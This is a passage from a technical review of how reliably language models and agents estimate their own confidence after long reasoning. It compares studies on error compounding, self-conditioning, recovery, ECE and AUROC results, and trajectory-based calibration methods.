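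Steps within a chain also differ in how likely they are to go wrong. Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that an error rate of 1% per token leaves a 100-token text correct only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while the context almost completely determines the rest. If only 5 of the 30 steps in the example could go wrong, the long chain would be right 90% of the time, like the short one. A correction based on the raw number of steps would then be wrong as well.

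A model can make an error in its working and still reach the right answer. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) broke multiplications, logic puzzles and a dynamic-programming problem into elementary operations and checked each one in the working of GPT-3 and GPT-4. They distinguish local errors, where the model gets an operation wrong on correct inputs (334 in the counting problem), from propagation errors, where it performs the operation correctly on a wrong input (the total of 544). Propagation errors were usually more common, which suggests that the models could do single steps but not combine them.

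When models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of their correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised answers. A scoring method that rejected any chain with a wrong step would have rejected most of the correct answers. These models predate current reasoning models, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

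### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model may also justify an early mistake with claims that it would otherwise reject. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then explained. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. When asked about their own false claims in separate sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

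Asking the models to reason before answering made them much more accurate, but 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved claims it could recognise as false when asked about them separately. This suggests that asking a model how confident it is at the end of a chain may get a worse answer than asking in a new session.

Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of past mistakes with a simpler task. They gave models a dictionary assigning a number to each of 100 common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

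To separate the effect of past mistakes from that of a long context, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

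Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before replying. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their totals didn't reliably help either, because the checks used up the context or contained new arithmetic mistakes.

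This is good evidence that mistakes in earlier replies need not cause new ones. It is weaker evidence about mistakes within a single chain, because the experiment removed the thinking from earlier turns and each reply began with fresh reasoning. Sinha and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for the result. Within a single chain, the 334 that the model wrote on its first line is still in its context when it writes the last line.

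In the 30-step example, self-conditioning would not change the 55%, because it begins only after a mistake has made the answer wrong. It matters when recovery is possible, because it makes recovery less likely. Step accuracy averaged over whole runs also understates how reliable the model is before its first mistake, because the average includes the extra errors that self-conditioning causes afterward.

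Earlier errors in a conversation can also make a model's usual accuracy on a question predict its accuracy in that conversation less well. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy over 50 attempts at each problem with and without two earlier wrong answers in the context. Across problems, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A confidence estimate from a prompt without errors could therefore be misleading once the context contains them.

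Agents act through tools, so their mistakes can persist outside the text. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that this is subjective. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original evidence for self-conditioning comes from invented histories with no environment. If an agent has saved the wrong file, deleting that step from its history leaves the file in place and removes the record of how it got there.

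### Recovery

The 30-step figure of 55% also assumes that a wrong chain stays wrong. Dziri and colleagues give a formula that allows for recovery. Let ε be the probability that a correct intermediate result becomes wrong at the next step, and c the probability that a wrong one becomes correct. If sₙ is the probability of being correct after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

As n grows, sₙ approaches c / (c + ε) rather than 0. Dziri and colleagues treat c as an upper limit on recovery and expect it to be far smaller than ε, because in their analysis a wrong result becomes right only by chance. A model that checks its work can have a much larger c. In the table below, ε is 2% throughout, and the last column shows the error from applying one correction to an equal mix of both lengths.

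| Recovery per step (c) | Right after 5 steps | Right after 30 steps | Error of a single correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 55% | 18 points |
| 5% | 91% | 75% | 8 points |
| 10% | 92% | 84% | 4 points |
| 50% | 96% | 96% | less than 0.1 points |

A model that repaired half of its wrong results at each step would be equally reliable at both lengths, and a single correction would be enough. Whether one correction is enough therefore depends heavily on how often models recover from errors.

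Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that reasoning models very often recover from disruptions to their reasoning. The researchers interrupted nine open-weight models at five points in their reasoning, inserted a wrong step, a false fact or irrelevant text, and let the model continue eight times. In most settings, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight runs on nearly all problems. Larger models recovered more often, and early interruptions did more damage than late ones. Short expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped models recover, and paraphrasing that removed these expressions lowered accuracy. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer after an inserted error.

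These results probably overstate recovery in ordinary use. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved. A different model wrote the false steps, and a model may detect such outside mistakes more easily than ones it would generate itself. Some of the inserted steps may also have been correct. Their printed example of an incorrect continuation, about a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it, correctly restates the problem.

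But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that adding other material to the context made models check their work less often and less effectively. The recovery rate therefore depends on the setting, and a correction fitted on short, clean prompts could produce overconfident estimates on long ones.

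Recovery also makes length and token confidence harder to interpret. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, inserted noise or errors could make a chain more than 200% longer, so a chain may be long because the model repaired a mistake. *ThinkRouter* (2026) examined a form of reasoning in which the model passes on a weighted blend of possible tokens instead of choosing one. In that setting, chains that led to wrong answers usually had fewer low-confidence steps than chains that led to right ones.

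### A bound on single-pass accuracy

Wan and colleagues argue that accuracy has an upper limit when a model has to combine several facts in a single reply. They study multi-hop questions, in which the model finds a fact in a supplied document at each hop and uses it to look for the next one. Their bound compares two quantities, both in bits. The information demand β is the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the document. For example, eight equally likely answers give 3 bits. The capacity C is the entropy of the model's output, which limits how much information the output can carry.

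An output can't remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, so at least β − C bits remain after the model has replied. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain if the answers are mostly right. With N possible answers and accuracy a, combining the two gives

h(a) + (1 − a) log₂(N − 1) ≥ β − C,

where h(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a, and never exceeds 1 bit. If the possible answers are about equally likely, it follows that a can be at most (C + 1) / β once β exceeds C + 1. With C = 200 and β = 402, for example, accuracy can't exceed 50%.

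The theorem is valid, but it probably does not explain failures on these questions. If the document contains all the necessary facts, the question and the document together determine the answer. β is then 0 no matter how hard the answer is to find, because entropy measures only missing information. Wan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that many similar names in the document leave all the candidates about equally likely. Even then, identifying one of 10,000 candidates takes only about 13 bits, which a short reply can carry. A longer reasoning chain can also carry more information, so the bound gives no reason to expect longer reasoning to lower accuracy.

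Wan and colleagues assumed that β grows with document length and exponentially with the number of hops, then fitted the curve to scores from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on synthetic questions. They did not measure β or C directly. For the 14B model with step-by-step prompting, the fitted demand reaches about 895 bits, far more than choosing among names in a document could require. On four-hop questions with a 4,000-token document, this model scored 0.49, above the fitted ceiling of 0.37, so the curve describes a trend in the scores rather than a limit on them.

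With step-by-step prompting, the 14B model scored 0.96 on one-hop questions with a 10,000-token document and 0.98 on four-hop questions with a 500-token document, but only 0.09 on four-hop questions with a 10,000-token document. If it had answered each of the four hops independently with 0.96 accuracy, it would have scored 0.85. Part of the drop may come from the benchmark's design, which adds more misleading sentences as the number of hops increases. Still, an estimate based on single-step accuracy would have been far too high for the whole problem.

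Splitting each question into separate calls, with one hop in each, raised the average score on questions with two to four hops from 0.73 to 0.86, but the score for four hops in the longest documents was still only 0.30. A model can be well calibrated even if there is a ceiling on its accuracy. However, a correction can lower confidence to 9% on the hardest questions only if its inputs distinguish them from the questions the model nearly always gets right.

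## What measurements show about confidence after long reasoning

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have conflicting results on whether long reasoning makes a model's confidence more trustworthy. Models trained to reason are usually better calibrated than similar models without that training, especially on problems where reasoning raises accuracy. Making the same model reason longer has mixed effects and can raise its confidence in answers that stay wrong. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers compared and how they asked models for confidence.

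### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found the clearest advantage for reasoning models. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of short factual questions (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) and four of multiple-choice exam questions. The models reasoned about each question, assessed their confidence and then chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

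Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their full results contain a fourth exception, in which a reasoning model had a slightly worse ECE on one set of mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). The results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are also identical to three decimal places on every measure and every set. This is probably a copying error, which would make six of the 36 comparisons unreliable. But Qwen3 has its own results in separate runs with other answer formats, and there its Brier score and AUROC were still better with thinking than without.

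In the three acknowledged exceptions, the ordinary model had a higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. It usually gave 95% confidence when its answer was among the options, and 85% when it had to choose the closest one. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned. A matching option is still evidence that the answer is right, but a question without options, like the counting problem, wouldn't provide that evidence.

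The factual questions are the fairest test because reasoning hardly changes accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time, with an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from the same family, was right 72.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.042. The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels, while the reasoning model spread its answers more widely. GLM-Z1, another reasoning model, was 7 points less accurate on NonambigQA than its non-reasoning counterpart but had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

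Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives, checks its work and backtracks. They cut each chain off at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence at each cutoff. The reasoning models' Brier scores generally improved at later cutoffs, while the ordinary models' scores showed no consistent improvement.

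They then removed parts of the chains that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| What the model saw | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full chain | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No assessment of its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No expressions of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
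| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration most, although accuracy stayed the same. This shows that the model's confidence responds to the doubts and competing answers in its chain. The result is weaker evidence that searching for alternatives itself improves calibration. Another model, GPT-4.1, had edited the chains to keep only the parts that supported the final answer, and anyone who reads only the arguments for a conclusion is likely to become more confident in it.

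Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made ECE worse but AUROC better. The model then gave nearly all its answers either 95% or 65% confidence, and those at 95% were generally right. If labelled examples are available, these overconfident scores may be a better starting point for post-hoc calibration than the original scores, because they rank the answers better.

Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow thinking. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. But forcing a reasoning model to continue by adding "Wait," to the end of its chain did not reliably improve calibration, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length.

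The advantage in calibration also depends on the answer format. Yoon and colleagues repeated the factual tests with four pairs of models that wrote a probability instead of choosing a level. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model's ECE was lower in only one of the four pairs. Its AUROC was still higher in all four pairs on both question sets. The improvement in ranking therefore looks more robust than the improvement in calibration.

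### When accuracy rises but confidence doesn't

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked models trained in three different ways to give their confidence as a percentage. Instruct models had ordinary training to follow instructions. Some reasoning models had supervised training on long reasoning chains written by a stronger model, and others also had reinforcement learning. On mathematics, science and logic, both kinds of reasoning model were more accurate and better calibrated than the instruct models.

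These improvements in ECE don't necessarily mean that the models became less overconfident. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE. Average confidence equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The table applies this bound to 60 AIME problems, which the models attempted five times each.

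| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 85% | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supervised | 65.7% | 0.240 | 90% | 0.813 |
| Skywork-32B | Supervised, then RL | 51.3% | 0.183 | 70% | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruct | 23.0% | 0.570 | 80% | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 68.0% | 0.136 | 82% | 0.942 |

If the models were overconfident throughout, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was slightly more confident than Qwen2.5-32B, and its ECE fell because it got far more problems right. The same holds for the two DeepSeek models. Skywork-32B, however, was less accurate than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but had a lower ECE, probably because it reported lower confidence. All three reasoning models also had a higher AUROC than the instruct model each was compared with, so their scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

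*Reasoning about Uncertainty* found the same dependence on accuracy in four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. Across five sets of questions, a model's ECE was almost always higher where its accuracy was lower. The correlation between ECE and accuracy was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four overall. A model that always reports about 90% confidence would produce this pattern, even though its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

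On factual questions, Zeng and colleagues found that the smaller reasoning models were often worse calibrated than instruct models. Yoon and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared two of the same models on other factual questions. SimpleQA contains difficult short questions, and FreshQA includes questions with false premises. In each cell, the first number is for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the second for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

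| Questions | Study | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 72%, 73% | 0.129, 0.042 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 52%, 49% | 0.297, 0.195 |
| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 35%, 36% | 0.438, 0.483 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 5%, 7% | 0.623, 0.702 |

The answer format probably explains part of this conflict. When Yoon and colleagues had these two models state their confidence as a number, ECE on NonambigQA was 0.374 for the instruct model and 0.380 for the reasoning model, so the advantage disappeared there too. Question difficulty also matters. A calibrated model would give its SimpleQA answers an average confidence of about 7%, but Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely went below 55% on TriviaQA, even with ten confidence levels available. A model that uses such a narrow range of confidence can look well calibrated on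 easy questions and very badly calibrated on hard ones.

The reasoning models in Zeng and colleagues' study also said "I don't know" much less often. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B left 76 and Skywork-32B left 63. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, and DeepSeek-R1 left 81. *AbstentionBench* also found that training for reasoning weakened abstention.

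On questions that only R1-Distill-Qwen-32B attempted, its accuracy was 3.7% and its ECE was 0.717, which suggests an average confidence of about 75%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, abstaining on these questions is better when the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the questions that DeepSeek-V3 had declined, but its accuracy was still only 11.4%.

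Training for reasoning may not have removed an ability to decline. The smaller reasoning models started from base models rather than the instruct models, so they may never have learned to decline as often. The difference in abstention doesn't explain all the difference in calibration. On the questions that the 32B models all attempted, accuracy was about 17% for each, but ECE was 0.591 for the instruct model, 0.640 after supervised training and 0.600 after reinforcement learning.

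### More reasoning in the same model

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so that the effect of additional reasoning could be measured without the training differences that affect comparisons between models. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where reasoning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more.

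The result mentioned in the introduction comes from the subset of these questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on this subset is 0, so ECE equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

That is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that calibration got worse overall. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, and its ECE on those wrong answers alone would be 0.70. Judging overall calibration also requires data on the right answers.

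Suppose a model has 80% confidence in each of 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and more reasoning raises its average confidence in the wrong ones to 87%. If confidence in the right answers also rises to 87%, ECE rises from 0.20 to 0.27 and AUROC stays at 0.5. If confidence in the right answers rises to 95% instead, with confidence in the wrong ones still at 87%, ECE rises to 0.38, but AUROC becomes 1 and a threshold of 90% would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

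On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that models reported lower confidence after longer chains, which were also less accurate. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, however, more reasoning made models more confident. These results are compatible because the first study compares different questions, while the second compares different amounts of reasoning about the same questions. A long chain often means that the question is hard. Forcing a model to reason longer about a given question doesn't make the question harder, and may give the model more text that supports its answer.

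*Reasoning about Uncertainty* also gave finished reasoning chains to a new session of the same model and asked how confident it was in the answer. When the prompt told the model to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mostly on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. A new session therefore doesn't reliably remove the influence of the original reasoning, perhaps because the model still reads the same arguments.

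*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes an explanation for overconfidence after long reasoning. Under this explanation, the first few tokens commit the chain to a hypothesis, and later tokens mostly agree with it. Confidence rises as agreement accumulates, while the chance of being right stays the same. Hiremath and Hiremath predict that calibration first improves with more reasoning and then gets worse.

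The experiment doesn't support the theory's predicted late increase in calibration error well. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions under four instructions, which ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a brief chain, 0.050 with a structured solution and 0.015 with the most reasoning, where the theory would predict the increase. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered only without reasoning, so its results don't show how reasoning affects calibration.

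The reported ECEs are also impossible if they describe the same answers as the other results, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 percentage points without reasoning and by 25 with the most reasoning, so the ECEs should have been at least 0.49 and 0.25.

If the reported accuracies and differences are correct, more reasoning roughly halved the model's overconfidence. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the rise in accuracy also conflicts with the assumption that the first hypothesis settles the answer. But the data are too limited for a firm conclusion either way, because only 42% of the replies contained a usable answer and confidence level, and uncertain replies may have been more likely to be excluded.

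*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they worked on each problem. The models first saw only the question and estimated how likely they were to get it right. They then solved it with step-by-step reasoning and rated their confidence in the answer in a separate prompt. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

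| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

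AUROC rose in five of the six cases. On mathematics, Claude's confidence ranked its answers no better than chance before solving and fairly well afterward. On logic, its ECE and AUROC both got worse. The increase in ECE is larger than the statistical uncertainty, but the 95% intervals for AUROC before and after solving overlap, so the drop in AUROC is less certain.

Kale suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty. However, the experiment limited each output to 450 tokens, which is very short for a difficult puzzle, so some answers may have been cut off before the model reached a conclusion. Claude's logic result is therefore evidence that confidence can get worse after an attempt at a problem, but it is weak evidence about reasoning chains of thousands of tokens.

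Kale also examined 200 wrong answers by hand. When the model had made up a fact or misused a theorem, its average confidence was 84% before solving and 76% afterward. A system that loses 3 points for an error releases answers above 75% confidence, so it would often release these wrong answers. Confidence was lowest for errors in reasoning, which suggests that a model's confidence partly reflects its difficulty with a problem. The change in confidence from before solving to after did not distinguish the kinds of error.

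### What different kinds of training do to confidence

The studies above asked models to state their confidence, whereas Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on problems from the same mixture of mathematics data, which makes the effects of the three methods easier to compare. In supervised training, the model imitated correct chains written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for a correct final answer. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own chains, and the larger model provided the target probabilities for each token.

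Their score measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. It takes the k most likely tokens and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

c = −(1/k) Σ ln pᵢ.

With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. A higher score means the model more strongly prefers one token. The score isn't a probability, so its ECE can't be computed until someone fits a function that converts it to a probability. Before then, the main test is whether the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

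Li and colleagues computed the score before the model wrote anything and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. They then averaged the score over each finished chain and compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the 10% of chains that scored highest. All values are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among top 10% |
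|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Selecting finished chains by confidence raised accuracy by 5.4 points after reinforcement learning but lowered it after both other kinds of training. Li and colleagues found that in the distilled model, right chains had higher confidence than wrong ones early on but lower confidence by the end. In the model trained with reinforcement learning, right and wrong chains had similar confidence at the start and diverged later.

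The reinforcement-learning score before reasoning, which Li and colleagues treat as unreliable, still carries some information. Its AUROC is 0.320, and reversing the order would give 0.680, the highest value in that column. However, one would need labelled problems to know to reverse it, and the direction might change with further training or on other kinds of problems.

They also tried using confidence only from the part of the chain where it was informative. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, a vote among the top 5% of chains then reached 63.5%. For the distilled model, a vote among the top 10% rose from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% of an ordinary majority vote. They chose these parts using AIME 2024, which was also one of the four tests, so the results may be slightly too favourable.

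With supervised training, stopping chains early when their recent tokens had low confidence raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens. The version that depends on position is harder to use in practice because it defines position as a share of the chain's final length, which is unknown while the model is still writing.

These results are compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning improves verbalised confidence, because a model can learn to write more sensible percentages at the end of its reasoning even if its token probabilities at the start are misleading. But the evidence on verbalised confidence is mixed. Zeng and colleagues found lower ECEs for Skywork-32B than for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model it was trained from, on both sets of factual questions. Yoon and colleagues tested the same two models and found slightly higher ECEs for Skywork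 on both of their question sets, 0.052 against 0.042 on TriviaQA and 0.219 against 0.195 on NonambigQA.

The effect of each kind of training on confidence therefore varies. A correction fitted to one model's final answers may not work for another version of the model, or for the same model halfway through its reasoning. Calibration also depends on the questions. In Kale's study, GPT-5.4's ECE after answering was about 0.19 on trivia, both in English and translated into Marathi, but 0.29 on new questions that native speakers wrote in Marathi about local events.

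### Agents halfway through a task

Agents often need to estimate their chances of success before they finish, because stopping early can save money or prevent damage. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that mean confidence halfway through was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Confidence at that point was also a poor predictor of which tasks would fail.

Part of the difficulty is that the outcome may depend on steps the agent hasn't taken yet. An agent that will overwrite the wrong file on its last step may have made no mistakes before then. An earlier mistake, such as a misread file, may also go unnoticed until a test fails.

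Rescaling could lower average confidence from 77% to 31%, but the tasks would still rank in the same order by confidence, so confidence would be no better at predicting which ones will fail.

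## Judging reliability from the whole reasoning trace

Rescaling can't make a poor confidence score rank answers better, but defenders of post-hoc calibration can reply that the problem is the score itself. A score taken from the final answer leaves out nearly everything the model wrote. If the reasoning contains signs that the answer may be wrong, such as a hesitant first step or an abandoned approach, one can also fit the correction to those signs without changing the model. Adding length as a second input improved the ranking in the example with 5-step and 30-step problems.

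*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) points out that, in principle, the best possible predictor that uses a whole trajectory is at least as good as the best one that uses only the last step. In practice, though, a predictor has to learn from a limited number of labelled runs and keep working on later tasks.

### Features of an agent's trajectory

Zhang, Xiong and Wu call their method Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It starts from the log-probability of every token that an agent wrote and summarises these in 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, and some how much it fluctuates within a step. Others cover the first and last steps separately, or record the number of steps and their lengths. The correction is a logistic regression on these features:

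q = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b).

This is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. Because that many weights could easily overfit a small sample, the fitting penalises large ones. One version keeps all 48 features, while a reduced version uses a penalty that can drop features by setting their weights to exactly zero.

Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC on 100 to 400 trajectories from SimpleQA and compared it with more flexible models, including a Transformer. HTC had a lower average error and varied much less between samples. The labels came from another language model and matched human experts' judgments on 90% to 95% of a checked subset, so some are probably wrong.

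The table compares the reduced version with the token confidence of the agent's last step after temperature scaling.

| Questions | Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| SimpleQA | HTC | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Last step, rescaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| GPQA | HTC | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Last step, rescaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
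| Humanity's Last Exam | HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

AUROC rose by 0.05 on SimpleQA and 0.10 on GPQA. Rescaling the last-step score couldn't have raised AUROC, so these gains support the defenders' reply. The most useful features on GPQA came mainly from the first and last steps, while those on SimpleQA were more varied.

The result on Humanity's Last Exam is the weakest evidence for the features, although it looks the most impressive. The ECEs and Brier scores imply that the agent got about 10% of these questions right. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so it couldn't get near 10%. Giving every answer a confidence of 10% would give a Brier score of 0.09, the same as HTC's. Most of the improvement probably comes from the intercept b, and Platt scaling of the last-step score would have been a fairer comparison.

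HTC transferred well between some tasks but not others. A version fitted on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine several facts, compared with 0.082 for a version fitted on HotpotQA. On GPQA, the SimpleQA version had an ECE of 0.304, compared with 0.102 for one fitted on GPQA, and its AUROC fell from 0.706 to 0.629.

Moving to a new task can make calibration much worse without affecting ranking. A version fitted on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, ranked answers to Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted on that exam (0.645 against 0.644), but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031, probably because right answers are much rarer on Humanity's Last Exam. Collecting some labelled answers from the new task could make it possible to correct the average confidence.

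Zhang and colleagues also fitted one calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of the reduced version fitted on GAIA. But its AUROC was also lower, 0.647 against 0.686, and its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from a constant confidence of 0.5. HTC also needs access to token probabilities.

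### A tree of claims about one run

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the text of a single run, without token probabilities or labelled examples. A language model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient for success. For example, if the agent had to fix a loop that skipped the last item in a list, one claim might be that the loop now covers every item, and another that the fix broke nothing else.

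The model then collects events from the trajectory that bear on each of the smallest claims. It marks each event as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. The last label is there because agents often stop without confirming that an action worked. In a separate call for each claim, a model writes down the probability that the claim is true, and the final confidence is the product:

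P(success) ≈ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ.

The product of the claims' probabilities is the exact probability of success if the task succeeds only when every claim is true and always when they all are, the probabilities are right, and the claims are independent given the trajectory. Six claims at 0.95 give 0.74. In one run, where an agent enrolled an employee in health insurance, claims with confidences of 0.93 to 0.96 gave 0.71 for the main objective. Including claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the overall confidence to 0.58.

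King and colleagues tested the method on runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) and SkillsBench (long tasks with supplied instructions). The table compares the graphs with asking for a confidence in the whole run. Both methods use Qwen-3.8 27B.

| Benchmark and success rate | Method | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | AUROC |
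|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 73% | Direct question | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 73% | Graph | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, 39% | Direct question | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, 39% | Graph | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench, 49% | Direct question | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| SkillsBench, 49% | Graph | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

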